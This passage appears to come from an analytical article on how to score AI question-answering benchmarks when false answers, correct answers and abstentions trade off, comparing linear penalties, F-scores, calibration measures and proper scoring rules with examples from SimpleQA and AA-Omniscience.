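Every system comes first under at least one rule, and system A falls from first place to last depending on the rule.

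### A picture of equal scores

A graph helps show why the rules disagree. Each system is a point (i, c), with its false-claim rate i on the horizontal axis and its accuracy c on the vertical axis. System D, which never answers, is at the origin, and a perfect system is at (0, 1). Systems that never abstain lie on the line from (0, 1) to (1, 0), and system A is halfway along it. A system moves up as it gives more correct answers and left as it gives fewer false ones.

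Each rule divides the graph into lines of equal score, like the contour lines on a map:

| Rule | Points with equal scores | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, with score s | c = s + L × i | Parallel lines of slope L |
| F-score f | c = f/(2 − f) × (1 + i) | Lines fanning out from (−1, 0) |
| Attempted accuracy r | c = r/(1 − r) × i | Lines fanning out from (0, 0) |
| Conditional hallucination rate h | c = 1 − i/h | Lines fanning out from (0, 1) |
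| Product P | c = P/(1 − i) − i | Curves |
| Rate mixture, 2:1, with score s | i = (1 − c) × (2c + 1 − 3s) | Curves |

Under a linear rule, the line through a system's point meets the vertical axis at that system's score. At L = 1, for example, system B's line meets the axis at 0.24, so B scores the same as a system with 24% correct answers and no false ones. A higher penalty makes the lines steeper, and at L = 0 they are horizontal.

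The F-score's lines all pass through (−1, 0), which no system can occupy. They get steeper towards the top of the graph, so the F-score penalises false answers more heavily in strong systems than in weak ones. The weighted version, F_β, moves the meeting point to (−β², 0), which is close to the origin for a small β and far to the left for a large one.

The system with the highest F-score also ranks first under a linear rule with some penalty L between 0 and 1. Systems with equal F-scores lie on a straight line, and all the other systems lie below the line through the winner. That line is also a line of equal linear scores with L = f/(2 − f), where f is the winner's F-score. L cannot exceed 1 because f cannot. For system B, L is 0.525/1.475, or 0.36.

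The product's equal-score curves slope downwards at first, so a system can give fewer correct answers and more false ones without changing its score. The curve through system A starts at 50% correct with no false answers, falls to 41% correct with 29% false, then climbs back to 50% correct with 50% false. The mixture's equal-score curves bend back on themselves, so a system with 12% false answers gets the same two-to-one mixture score whether 71% or 79% of its answers are correct.

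### Systems that are better on both counts

If one system gives more correct answers than another and fewer false ones, it lies above and to the left of the other on the graph. It ranks higher under every linear rule with L above 0. It also ranks higher on the F-score, 2c/(1 + c + i), because that score rises with c and falls with i.

The product can rank such a pair in the wrong order. A system with 43 correct answers, no false ones and 57 abstentions is better than system B on both counts, but its product is lower (0.430, compared with 0.492 for B).

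The rate mixture can do the same near the top of the scale. Claude Fable 5.2 answers about 79% of AA-Omniscience questions correctly and 12% falsely, which gives it a two-to-one mixture of 0.670. A model with 86% correct and 11% false would do better on both counts but score only 0.645, because it would give false answers to 11 of every 14 questions it didn't get right, compared with about 12 of every 21 for Fable.

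Sometimes a real model gives both more correct answers and fewer false ones than another, so it ranks higher at any penalty for false answers. GPT-6 Astra did this against its predecessor in the tests by Artificial Analysis (2026). In the *Nature* experiment by Kalai and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro answered 71% of the SimpleQA questions correctly and 28% falsely when the prompt stated no scoring rule. The other three models answered between 37% and 49% correctly and between 30% and 47% falsely, so Gemini ranks first of the four at any penalty.

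### The crossover penalty

The penalty matters when the system with more correct answers also has more false ones. Call it system 1 and the more cautious one system 2. Their linear scores are equal when

c1 − L × i1 = c2 − L × i2

L = (c1 − c2) / (i1 − i2)

This value of L is the crossover penalty. System 1 scores higher when L is below it, and system 2 scores higher when L is above it. The crossover penalty is the slope of the line that joins the two systems on the graph.

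For systems A and B, the crossover penalty is (50 − 42)/(50 − 18) = 8/32 = 0.25. For B and C it is 17/15, or 1.13, and for C and D it is 25/3, or 8.33. These three values divide the possible penalties into four ranges:

| Penalty L | Break-even probability | First |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | Below 20% | A |
| 0.25 to 1.13 | 20% to 53% | B |
| 1.13 to 8.33 | 53% to 89% | C |
| Above 8.33 | Above 89% | D |

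The break-even probability at each boundary is the share of extra answers that are right. System A attempts 40 more questions than system B and gets eight more right, which is 20% of the extra answers. Choosing A over B is therefore worthwhile only for someone whose break-even probability is below 20%.

When a rising penalty changes which system ranks first, the new leader always has fewer false answers and fewer correct ones than the old leader. Some changes in the order don't affect first place. Systems A and C have equal scores at L = 25/47 (about 0.53), but B scores higher than both at that point.

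A system can also rank below first at every penalty even though no other system beats it on both measures. Suppose system E has 30 correct answers and 10 false ones, which puts it between B and C on both measures. At L = 1.13, B and C tie at 21.6 points and E scores 18.7. At every other penalty, B or C is also ahead of E. Randomly sending 47% of the questions to B and the rest to C would do better than E, giving about 33 correct answers and 10 false ones.

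### o4-mini and GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA

Even a small penalty for false answers can change which model ranks first. Kalai and colleagues gave two small OpenAI models the SimpleQA questions without stating a scoring rule. The older model, o4-mini, answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% falsely, and abstained on 2.6%. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% falsely, and abstained on 63.2%. If a correct answer earns one point and an abstention earns zero, GPT-5-mini ranks first once the penalty for a false answer exceeds about 0.08 points.

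The older model is 4.6 points more accurate, but its false-answer rate is 56.0 points higher, so the crossover penalty is 4.6/56.0, or about 0.08. GPT-5-mini therefore ranks first if a false answer does at least a tenth as much harm as a correct answer does good. An earlier OpenAI post by Kalai and colleagues gave rounded figures of 24% correct and 75% false for o4-mini, and 22% and 26% for gpt-5-thinking-mini, which put the crossover at about 0.04.

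Of the other rules in the first table, all the ones below favour GPT-5-mini:

| Rule | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.6 | 16.0 |
| F-score | 20.9 | 23.4 |
| Product | 22.6 | 29.1 |
| Attempted accuracy | 21.1 | 43.5 |
| Rate mixture, 2:1 | 14.8 | 35.7 |
| Net score | −56.2 | −4.8 |

The accuracy ranking reverses when the prompt says that there is no penalty and asks for a best guess. Under that prompt, GPT-5-mini answered 21.8% of questions correctly and 76.7% falsely, compared with 20.2% and 79.3% for o4-mini. GPT-5-mini is better on both measures, so it ranks first at every penalty for false answers. Its lower accuracy under the ordinary prompt came from declining to guess, and it seems to have slightly more knowledge than o4-mini.

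The same formula can compare GPT-5-mini's scores with and without an instruction to guess. With the instruction, it answered an additional 61.7% of the questions. Its correct answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its false ones by 55.9, so only about 9% of the extra answers were right. The two scores are equal when the penalty for a false answer is 5.8/55.9, or about 0.10. At any higher penalty, GPT-5-mini scores better without the instruction.

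### The leaders on AA-Omniscience

When AA-Omniscience launched in November 2025, a different model led on each of its three measures. Jackson and colleagues reported that Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, both at 39%, with Grok 4 slightly ahead. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index score, 4.8, with 36% accuracy. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest conditional hallucination rate, 26%, with 16% accuracy.

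Grok 4 answered about 39% of the questions falsely (0.64 × 61, using its conditional rate of 64%), compared with about 49% for GPT-5 and 31% (36 − 4.8) for Claude 4.1 Opus.

Gemini 3 Pro took first place on the index soon after the launch, with about 53% correct answers and 40% false ones. Its score was 13 points, according to The Decoder. The next table gives the crossover penalties for several pairs of models, listing the model with more correct answers first. The data for two later models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, come from Artificial Analysis (2026).

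| Pair | Extra correct | Extra false | Crossover penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus | 3 | 18 | 0.2 |
| Grok 4 and Claude 4.1 Opus | 3 | 8 | 0.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.1 Opus | 17 | 9 | 1.9 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus and Claude 4.5 Haiku | 20 | 9 | 2.1 |

Most of the inputs are rounded to whole percentages, so the results are approximate. The crossover for Grok 4 and Claude 4.1 Opus, for instance, could be anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.5.

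Claude 4.1 Opus beats Grok 4 at a penalty of L = 1 and would still beat it at L = 0.5, though perhaps only narrowly. Gemini 3 Pro leads Claude 4.1 Opus only when the penalty is below about 2. At L = 3 the three models at the bottom of the table reverse order, with Claude 4.5 Haiku at about −50 points, Claude 4.1 Opus at −58 and Gemini 3 Pro at −67. All three score far below the zero that a system would get for never answering, so their ranking at that penalty reflects how much harm they do.

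The subject of the questions also affected which model ranked first. With the penalty fixed at 1, Jackson and colleagues found that Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics.

By September 2026 the scores were much higher, but three different models still led on the three measures. On the leaderboard that Jackson and colleagues set up, Claude Fable 5.1 was first on accuracy and GPT-6 Astra was first on the index. The lowest conditional rate belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. The current leaders come from Artificial Analysis, which now uses the revised questions of version 1.1:

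| Date | Accuracy | Net score | Conditional hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025, at launch | Grok 4, 39% | Claude 4.1 Opus, 4.8 | Claude 4.5 Haiku, 26% |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1, 67% | GPT-6 Astra, 44 | MiniCPM5-1B, 1% |
| Late 2026, version 1.1 | Claude Fable 5.2, 79% | Claude Fable 5.2, 67 | Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, 4% |

Claude Fable 5.2 now leads on both accuracy (L = 0) and net score (L = 1), so it must also lead at every penalty L in between. This is because its lead over any other model changes linearly with L, so a lead that is positive at both ends is positive throughout. Fable 5.2 must also have the highest F-score, since the model with the highest F-score always ranks first at some penalty between 0 and 1.

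Fable 5.2's lead probably does not extend to high penalties. At L = 3 it scores about 43, which a model with a conditional hallucination rate of 4% would beat if it answered more than about half of the questions correctly. At L = 9 Fable 5.2 scores about −29, and an accuracy of 12% would be enough for the same model to beat it, even allowing for rounding. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon are large enough that they very probably exceed 12%. The much smaller LFM3-1.7B, with a rate of 8%, would need an accuracy of about 25%.

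### Reversals smaller than the sampling error

A test contains only a sample of the questions that someone might ask, and a different sample would give slightly different scores. If each system answered its own random sample of N questions, the 95% margin of error for the difference between their linear scores would be about

1.96 × √((V1 + V2) / N)

V = c + L² × i − (c − L × i)²

V is the variance of a system's points per question. The margin comes out as a fraction, so multiplying it by 100 gives points.

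On 100 questions, the margin of error for the difference in accuracy between systems A and B is 14 points, so A's lead of eight points could easily be chance. The margin for the difference in net score is 24 points, about the same as B's lead. With 1,000 questions, the margins shrink to about 4 and 8 points, and both leads are clear. Confirming A's lead of 0.8 points on the product would take more than 20,000 questions.

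A reversal is well supported only if each system's lead, under the rule that favours it, is larger than the margin of error. The reversal between Grok 4 and Claude 4.1 Opus meets this condition. On 6,000 questions, Grok leads by about 3 points on accuracy, with a margin of 1.7, and Claude leads by about 4 points on the index, with a margin of 3. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 44 on the index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 43. That lead is smaller than the margin, again about 3 points, so either might have ranked first on another set of questions.

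Jackson and colleagues ran the test ten times on a sample of models and found that each model's index score had a standard deviation below 0.005. This measures only how much a score varies when a model answers the same questions again, not how much it would vary with different questions. Version 1.1 has half as many questions as the original test, so its margins of error are about 40% wider for models with the same shares.

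These margins are usually too wide, because both models answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong. A paired test accounts for this overlap. Kalai and colleagues used a permutation test, which repeatedly swaps the two models' results on randomly chosen questions and counts how often the gap is as large as the real one. When o4-mini and GPT-5-mini had to guess, their accuracy differed by 1.6 points. That is within the 1.7-point margin from the formula above, but the permutation test found that chance alone would produce such a gap less than 1% of the time.

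Adding more questions does not correct for errors in the answer key. About 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty. They probably affect most models in a similar way, but in principle they could account for a gap as small as 1.6 points.

The crossover penalty also has a margin of error, which can be very wide when the two systems have similar results. o4-mini and GPT-5-mini differ so much in false answers that their crossover is between about 0.05 and 0.11. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 differ by only 1.8 points on each measure, and the margins of error are almost as large as the differences. Their crossover could be close to zero or above 10, so the calculated value of 1.0 is very uncertain.

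### Publishing the shares and a range of penalties

Publishers should report c, i and a for every system, then give scores at several penalties. Readers can calculate any short-answer score in the first table from these three shares, but they can't recover the shares from a single score. If a test grades partly correct answers separately, publishers should report that share too. They should also give the number of questions and the prompt. The prompt matters because an instruction to guess was enough to reverse the order of o4-mini and GPT-5-mini.

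Here are those two models under the ordinary prompt, with a silent system for comparison:

| System | Correct / false / abstained | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6 / 76.8 / 2.6 | 20.6 | −56.2 | −209.8 | −670.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0 / 20.8 / 63.2 | 16.0 | −4.8 | −46.4 | −171.2 |
| Silent system | 0 / 0 / 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The older model ranks first when L, the penalty for a false answer, is below 0.08. GPT-5-mini ranks first from 0.08 to 0.77 (16.0/20.8), and at higher penalties a system that never answers beats both. That silent system ranks first whether the penalty is one point or nine, so a reader who is unsure between those two values doesn't need to choose.

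This table needs only one set of shares because the prompt did not mention a penalty. If the prompt states one, the publisher has to rerun the test and report new shares for each value of L.

A leaderboard with room for only one score can still show the penalty it uses for false claims and the nearest penalty at which two systems would swap places. At AA-Omniscience's launch, the note under the ranking could have read: "This ranking uses a penalty of 1. Grok 4 would rank above Claude 4.1 Opus at penalties below about 0.4."

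## Is a linear rule the right one? The argument and its premises

A linear rule scores a system at c − L × i, where L is the number of correct answers it takes to offset one false one. The case for it comes from decision theory and has four premises:

1. A score should track the expected value of a system's answers to the people who use them.
2. The value of one answer doesn't depend on the other answers.
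3. A false answer costs a fixed multiple of what a correct one gains.
4. It is enough to know whether each reply was correct, false or an abstention.

If answers don't affect each other's value, the value of a whole test is the sum of the values of the single replies. If only the three outcomes matter, each reply has one of three values. Let an abstention be worth 0 and a correct answer g, so that a false answer costs L × g. Over N questions, the total is

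g × N × c − L × g × N × i = g × N × (c − L × i)

Since g and N are the same for every system, dropping them doesn't change the ranking. If some questions matter more than others, g varies by question, and the rule is still linear but must weight each question in proportion to its g.

Ferrer, in *No Need for Ad-hoc Substitutes* (2025), makes a similar assumption, that each decision has a cost that depends on what is actually true. Averaging this cost over the data gives the expected cost, which Ferrer considers better than the usual alternatives for any application.

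### Should a score measure value to users?

Kalai and colleagues argue that a score should approximate the usefulness of a response, because developers optimize for scores when they choose data, designs and training methods. If a score approximates usefulness poorly, an overconfident or overcautious model can score higher than one that expresses uncertainty well. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats minimizing total cost as the usual goal in building a classifier.

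Some tests have another purpose. Epoch AI's version of SimpleQA Verified measures what models know, which is a good reason to use L = 0, but the result doesn't help anyone choose a system to rely on.

An expected value also does not account for risk. A hospital might accept a lower average score in exchange for a smaller chance of a disastrous month. Over thousands of unrelated answers, good and bad luck mostly cancel out, so the average is a fair guide. It is a worse guide when errors occur together, such as when a model gives the same false answer to everyone who asks a particular question.

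### Does the value of an answer depend on the others?

*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes independent decisions from decisions that share a fixed quota. If a hospital has ten intensive care beds, giving one patient a bed leaves fewer for the rest. Factual questions have no such quota, but a false answer can make a user doubt the next answer, even if the next one is true.

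Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues measured this effect with a betting game in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023). Participants saw 60 questions, each with an answer and a stated confidence from a simulated AI system, and bet up to 10 cents on whether the answer was right. For one group, the stated confidence was a fair guide throughout. Another group saw ten questions of the same kind, then five wrong answers given with high confidence, then 45 more questions like the first ten. The average bet was 7 cents in the first group and 5 cents in the second, whose trust had not recovered by the end.

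In a further experiment, Dhuliawala and colleagues varied the number of confident errors:

| Confident errors | Average bet, up to question 40 | Earnings from question 19 onwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 207¢ |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 188¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 193¢ |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 158¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 147¢ |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 118¢ |

The average bet stopped falling after about five errors, so trust did not decline in proportion to the number of errors. Later earnings came closer to a proportional decline. Compared with no errors, five, seven and nine errors reduced them by 49, 60 and 89 cents, or between 8.6 and 9.9 cents per error. The figures for one and three errors were 19 and 5 cents per error, but they come from smaller differences. The errors did make later answers less useful, which contradicts the premise, but a fixed penalty per error would still have predicted most of the loss. The experiment covered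 only a single burst of errors in a short session.

Hallucinations do not reduce every user's trust. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. Among those who used language models, 49% said that hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% reported a minor loss and 31% a significant one. Ryser and colleagues also cite a global study in which 66% of employees relied on a model's output without checking it. For people who keep using a model as before, each false answer causes separate harm, as the linear rule assumes.

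Other people may start to check every answer. Suppose that checking always exposes a false answer, and that the effort of checking any answer offsets a fifth of the value of a correct one. A correct answer is then worth 0.8 and a false one −0.2, so the total is 0.8 × c − 0.2 × i, which is a linear rule with L = 0.25. Per 100 questions, systems A and B from the running example are worth 30 points each to such a person, and system C is worth 19.4.

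Checking therefore limits the harm from false answers. Someone with L = 4 who trusted every answer from system B would get 42 − 72 = −30, but could get 30 by checking. High penalties suit people who can't easily check answers or don't check them.

### A user who leaves below 80%

A sharp cut-off is harder for a linear rule to handle. Suppose a user abandons any system with an attempted accuracy below 80%, and otherwise loses as much from a false answer as they gain from a correct one. Systems A (50%) and B (70%) are worth nothing to this user, while system C (89%) is worth 25 − 3 = 22. The table compares these values with the scores under several rules, in points out of 100:

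| Rule | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to this user | 0 | 0 | 22 | C, then A and B tied |
| Net score (L = 1) | 0 | 24 | 22 | B, C, A |
| Linear, L = 4 | −150 | −30 | 13 | C, B, A |
| Attempted accuracy | 50 | 70 | 89 | C, B, A |
| Rate mixture, 2:1 | 33.3 | 51.0 | 48.7 | B, C, A |
| F-score | 50.0 | 52.5 | 39.1 | B, A, C |
| Product | 50.0 | 49.2 | 27.2 | A, B, C |

The net score puts the wrong system first, even though it uses this user's penalty for a false answer. But the F-score and the product, both nonlinear, put the only useful system last. Attempted accuracy puts C first here, but it would rank a system that gave only one answer, and got it right, above C.

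A penalty of 4 also puts C first. The break-even probability is then 80%, so a system's score is positive only if the user would keep that system. But this penalty can still misrank the systems that the user keeps. Suppose system G has 33 correct answers and 8 false ones (80.5% of attempts correct), and system H has 75 and 19 (79.8%). The user gets 25 points from G, 22 from C and nothing from H. A linear rule ranks G above C only if L is below 8/5, or 1.6, and ranks C above H only if L is above 50/16, or about 3.1, so no linear rule can do both.

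The solution is to apply the cut-off first and then the net score. The combined rule is nonlinear, but unlike the F-score, it follows from what this user does.

Real users rarely know a system's accuracy so precisely. Suppose they judge by the first ten attempted answers and leave if fewer than eight are right. About 92% would keep system C, and 38% would keep system B. Averaged over all users, including those who leave, the next 100 questions are worth about 20 points with C (0.92 × 22) and 9 with B (0.38 × 24). The cut-off is now gradual, but C is still well ahead, even though the net score would still rank B first.

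### Does a false answer always cost the same multiple?

The harm from an error varies widely between uses. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, score a system in dollars, with prices for each error, each abstention and each second of delay. They suggest that an error probably costs over $100 in medical note-taking and perhaps $1 in a shop's search engine. For medical diagnosis, they multiply a lawsuit payout of $500,000 by a 1-in-1,500 chance that an error leads to a lawsuit, which gives $333. (That is the expected cost to the doctor, and it leaves out the harm to patients who never sue.)

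Such prices determine L. If a correct answer costs nothing, an error costs E and an abstention costs X, then

L = (E − X) / X

Suppose a doctor spends $5 worth of time writing a note that the system declined to write, and an error costs $100. Then L is (100 − 5)/5 = 19. If a failed search costs a shop 50 cents and a wrong result costs it $1, L is (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = 1.

A general test may contain both low-stakes and high-stakes questions. Suppose the penalty L is 0.5 for 90 of its 100 questions and 20 for the other ten, so the average is 2.45. At the average penalty, system B loses about 44 points for its 18 false answers. It should lose 9 points if all of them are on low-stakes questions, but 184.5 if nine are on high-stakes ones. The average penalty gives the right total only if the rate of false answers is the same in both groups.

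It also encourages the wrong behaviour. With L = 2.45, a system should answer when it is at least 71% likely to be right. That is too cautious for the low-stakes questions, where the break-even probability is 33%, and not cautious enough for the high-stakes ones, where it is 95%.

One reply is to give each question its own penalty. The score is still a sum over questions, but someone has to judge the stakes of each one. Kalai and colleagues suggest that if the prompt doesn't mention the stakes, such penalties could help test whether a model recognizes for itself how serious an error would be.

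Another reply is to state the threshold in the prompt, as open rubrics do. But Terven and colleagues had little success in training a model to follow a stated threshold. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) varied the threshold at random while training a 4-billion-parameter model, also with little success. The model's refusal rate hardly changed with the threshold, and the model refused too often even at a threshold of zero.

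A publisher can also average over a range of thresholds. Take the version of the linear rule in which a correct answer earns 1 − t and a false one loses t. If a system gives the same replies whatever the threshold, its average score depends only on the average value of t:

all thresholds from 0 to 1 equally likely: 0.5 × c − 0.5 × i

all thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9 equally likely: 0.3 × c − 0.7 × i

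The upper line is half the net score, which is an argument for L = 1 when a publisher has no idea which threshold users need. The lower line corresponds to L = 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. But the argument depends on how the rule is scaled. If a correct answer earned 1 point at every threshold, the penalty for a wrong answer would be t/(1 − t), which grows so fast near t = 1 that its average over the full range is infinite.

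Flores and colleagues recommend averaging only over plausible thresholds. Doctors deciding whether to order a biopsy, for instance, might consider thresholds from 5% to 20%. A score that averages over every threshold gives weight to values that no doctor would use. The exact range may not matter much, since Zellinger and Thomson note that the best model often stays the same over a wide range of prices.

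### Are three outcomes enough?

The three outcomes don't record how confident a system said it was. Suppose two systems give the same false answer, one with a stated confidence of 95% and the other with 55%. Both answers count fully towards i, but a careful reader would probably check the second. Too little confidence can also do harm. In one of the betting experiments by Dhuliawala and colleagues, participants who had seen five correct answers with low confidence later earned 4.2 cents per question. Those who had seen five confident errors earned 4.0 cents, and the control group earned 5.2.

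A proper scoring rule grades the stated confidence. It is called proper because a system gets its best expected score by stating its real chance of being right. With p and r as in the Decision Score (the stated probability, and 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one), the two best-known rules are

Brier score = (p − r)²

logarithmic score = −ln(p) if the answer is right, −ln(1 − p) if it is wrong

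Lower is better for both. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the expected scores are:

| Stated confidence | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 100% | 0.30 | infinite |

Both scores are best at a stated confidence of 70%. The Brier score penalizes 50% and 90% equally, while the logarithmic score penalizes the overconfident 90% more, and its penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as confidence approaches certainty.

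Like the Decision Score, these rules average a linear rule over all thresholds. Flores and colleagues explain that the Brier score gives every threshold equal weight, while the logarithmic score gives extra weight to thresholds near 0 and 1. Wu and colleagues derive training rewards for language models in the same way. Proper scoring rules drop the premise about three outcomes but still assume independence, because each question's score depends only on the reply to that question.

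A Brier score alone is a poor measure of how good the answers are. A system that gets every open-ended question wrong and states 0% confidence each time has a perfect Brier score of 0. Artificial Analysis' Decision Score avoids this problem by adding credit for right answers.

In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models and asked for a confidence with each answer. Choosing at random among four options and stating 25% gives an expected Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the models did worse. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate model, at 82.7%. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first by Brier score, but this difference in ranking means little because both models' Brier scores round to 0.103. The contrast is clearer for a human volunteer who, with internet access and a minute per question, got only 70.5% right but had a Brier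 score of 0.105.

### Why calibration error can't replace the false-claim rate

When a system is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right, for example. The usual measure is expected calibration error. The tester sorts answers into bands by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each band, and averages the gaps, weighting each band by its number of answers.

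This measures whether the confidence is accurate, not whether the answers are true. Compare two invented systems that answer every question:

| Stated confidence | Right answers | Calibration error | False-claim rate | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 30% | 30% | 0% | 70% | 0.21 |
| Always 100% | 90% | 10% | 10% | 0.10 |

The first system has perfect calibration but gives seven times as many false answers as the second. The Brier score ranks the second higher because the score also depends on how often a system is right. Similarly, a version of Wu and colleagues' small model that states its confidence had about the same calibration error on SimpleQA as Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it answered far fewer questions correctly.

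Calibration error also depends on the choice of bands, since overconfident and underconfident answers in the same band can cancel out. In *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, Ferrer and Ramos (2025) prefer calibration loss, which they derive from proper scoring rules. Calibration loss has a firmer basis but, like calibration error, it assesses only the confidence.

Calibration is therefore more useful alongside a truthfulness score than as a replacement for one. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) propose that language research in general report a calibration score next to each field's main performance measure. They point out that calculating it requires only a confidence and a verdict for each answer.

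### The Distributional Correctness Score

A model's uncertainty can lean towards a wrong answer or towards "I don't know". Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, proposes a score that separates the two. The tester offers "I don't know" as one of the options in a multiple-choice question and reads off the probability the model assigns to each option. With the default weights, the Distributional Correctness Score (DCS) is

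DCS = (probability of correct − probability of wrong) × (1 − probability of "I don't know")

In Burns's example, two models both give the correct option 40%, which makes it their top choice. One puts 59% on wrong options and 1% on "I don't know", while the other puts 21% and 39%:

(0.40 − 0.59) × 0.99 = −0.188

(0.40 − 0.21) × 0.61 = +0.116

Accuracy and the net score both give each model a full point if only its top choice is graded. But the net score differs between the models if each one samples its reply from these probabilities. Over many attempts, the averages would be −0.19 and +0.19, the same as the first brackets in the two calculations. Much of the distinction therefore comes from using all the probabilities, which a linear rule can also do.

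Burns tested six small and medium-sized models on 12 benchmarks, and on half of the benchmarks every model had a negative DCS. DCS can differ greatly from the net score, which is based on a model's top choices. On TruthfulQA, Mistral 7B had a net score of 0.1 out of 100 but a DCS of −33.8. It chose correct and false answers almost equally often, but on average it gave more probability to wrong options than to the correct one.

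The DCS is deliberately not a proper scoring rule. Suppose a model thinks one of two options has a 60% chance of being right and the other 40%. If it reports 60% and 40%, its expected DCS is 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.04. If it reports 100% and 0%, its expected DCS is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20. The score rewards the model for reporting certainty when it has only a moderate belief. Burns defends this on the grounds that factual questions have fixed answers, so the aim is to reward abstention over confident error, not to obtain accurate probabilities. But a model trained on the DCS could become more certain than it should be whenever it leans towards an answer.

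### What nonlinear rules offer

The F-score balances recall and precision, which correspond here to accuracy and attempted accuracy. According to Powers, van Rijsbergen derived it from the assumption that a user has a particular trade-off between the two in mind. This makes sense for one person's search, because someone who has found two relevant documents out of 100 may gain more from the next one than someone who already has 90.

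Rewarding balance makes less sense for a test whose questions stand for requests from many different people, because a correct answer to one person's question doesn't make a correct answer to another's less valuable. The case for balance is better for long answers, where a tenth detail is often worth less to a reader than the first. A minimum attempt rate provides a simpler kind of balance. If a help desk is worth running only when it handles at least half of all requests, its operator can exclude systems that answer fewer and rank the rest with a linear rule.

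The F-score also gives a silent system a score of zero, but it does so by rewarding attempts as such, which Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, calls an "odd thing to reward". When two systems have equal net scores, the one that attempts more questions has the higher F-score, even if its extra answers are half right and half wrong. For example, System B has an F-score of 0.525, while a system with the same net score from 24 correct answers and no false ones has an F-score of 0.387.

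A linear rule with a minimum attempt rate also excludes the silent system, and it doesn't reward extra attempts above the minimum. Ferrer would rather keep the comparison with a system that makes the same decision every time, because scoring below such a system shows that something has gone wrong. On a linear score, the silent system's zero is the baseline for this comparison.

Finally, a publisher who uses an F-score doesn't have to choose a penalty. A minimum attempt rate would instead add a second number to choose. But a publisher with no particular use in mind could choose L = 1 and defend it with the argument from averaging over all thresholds, whereas the F-score's built-in penalty has no such defence.

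### Can any single number stand alone?

A result in *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (Şenol, 2026) shows how favourable figures can leave out a drawback. Şenol gave 11 models the multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, using a procedure that makes a model rate its own knowledge before it answers. Compared with ordinary step-by-step prompting, attempted accuracy rose from 86.9% to 89.7% on average, and the false-claim rate fell from 13.1% to 8.9%. Both measures improved for every model.

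However, the models answered only 87.6% of the questions, so the share of all questions they answered correctly fell from 86.9% to 78.7%. The crossover penalty is 8.2/4.2, or about 2. At L = 1 the procedure lowers the score from 73.8 to 69.8, but at L = 3 it raises the score from 47.6 to 52.0. Şenol insists that readers consider attempted accuracy together with the share of questions attempted, since neither is enough by itself.

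The usual reply is that people will rank systems anyway. Kalai and colleagues observe that others often use accuracy as the headline figure for SimpleQA, despite its creators' intentions. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024. Accuracy was the most common measure of binary classifiers at two of the conferences, appearing in more than half of the papers, while the Brier score and the logarithmic score were rare at all three. If a publisher lists several rates and no overall score, many readers will probably sort the list by accuracy, which is a linear rule with a penalty of zero.
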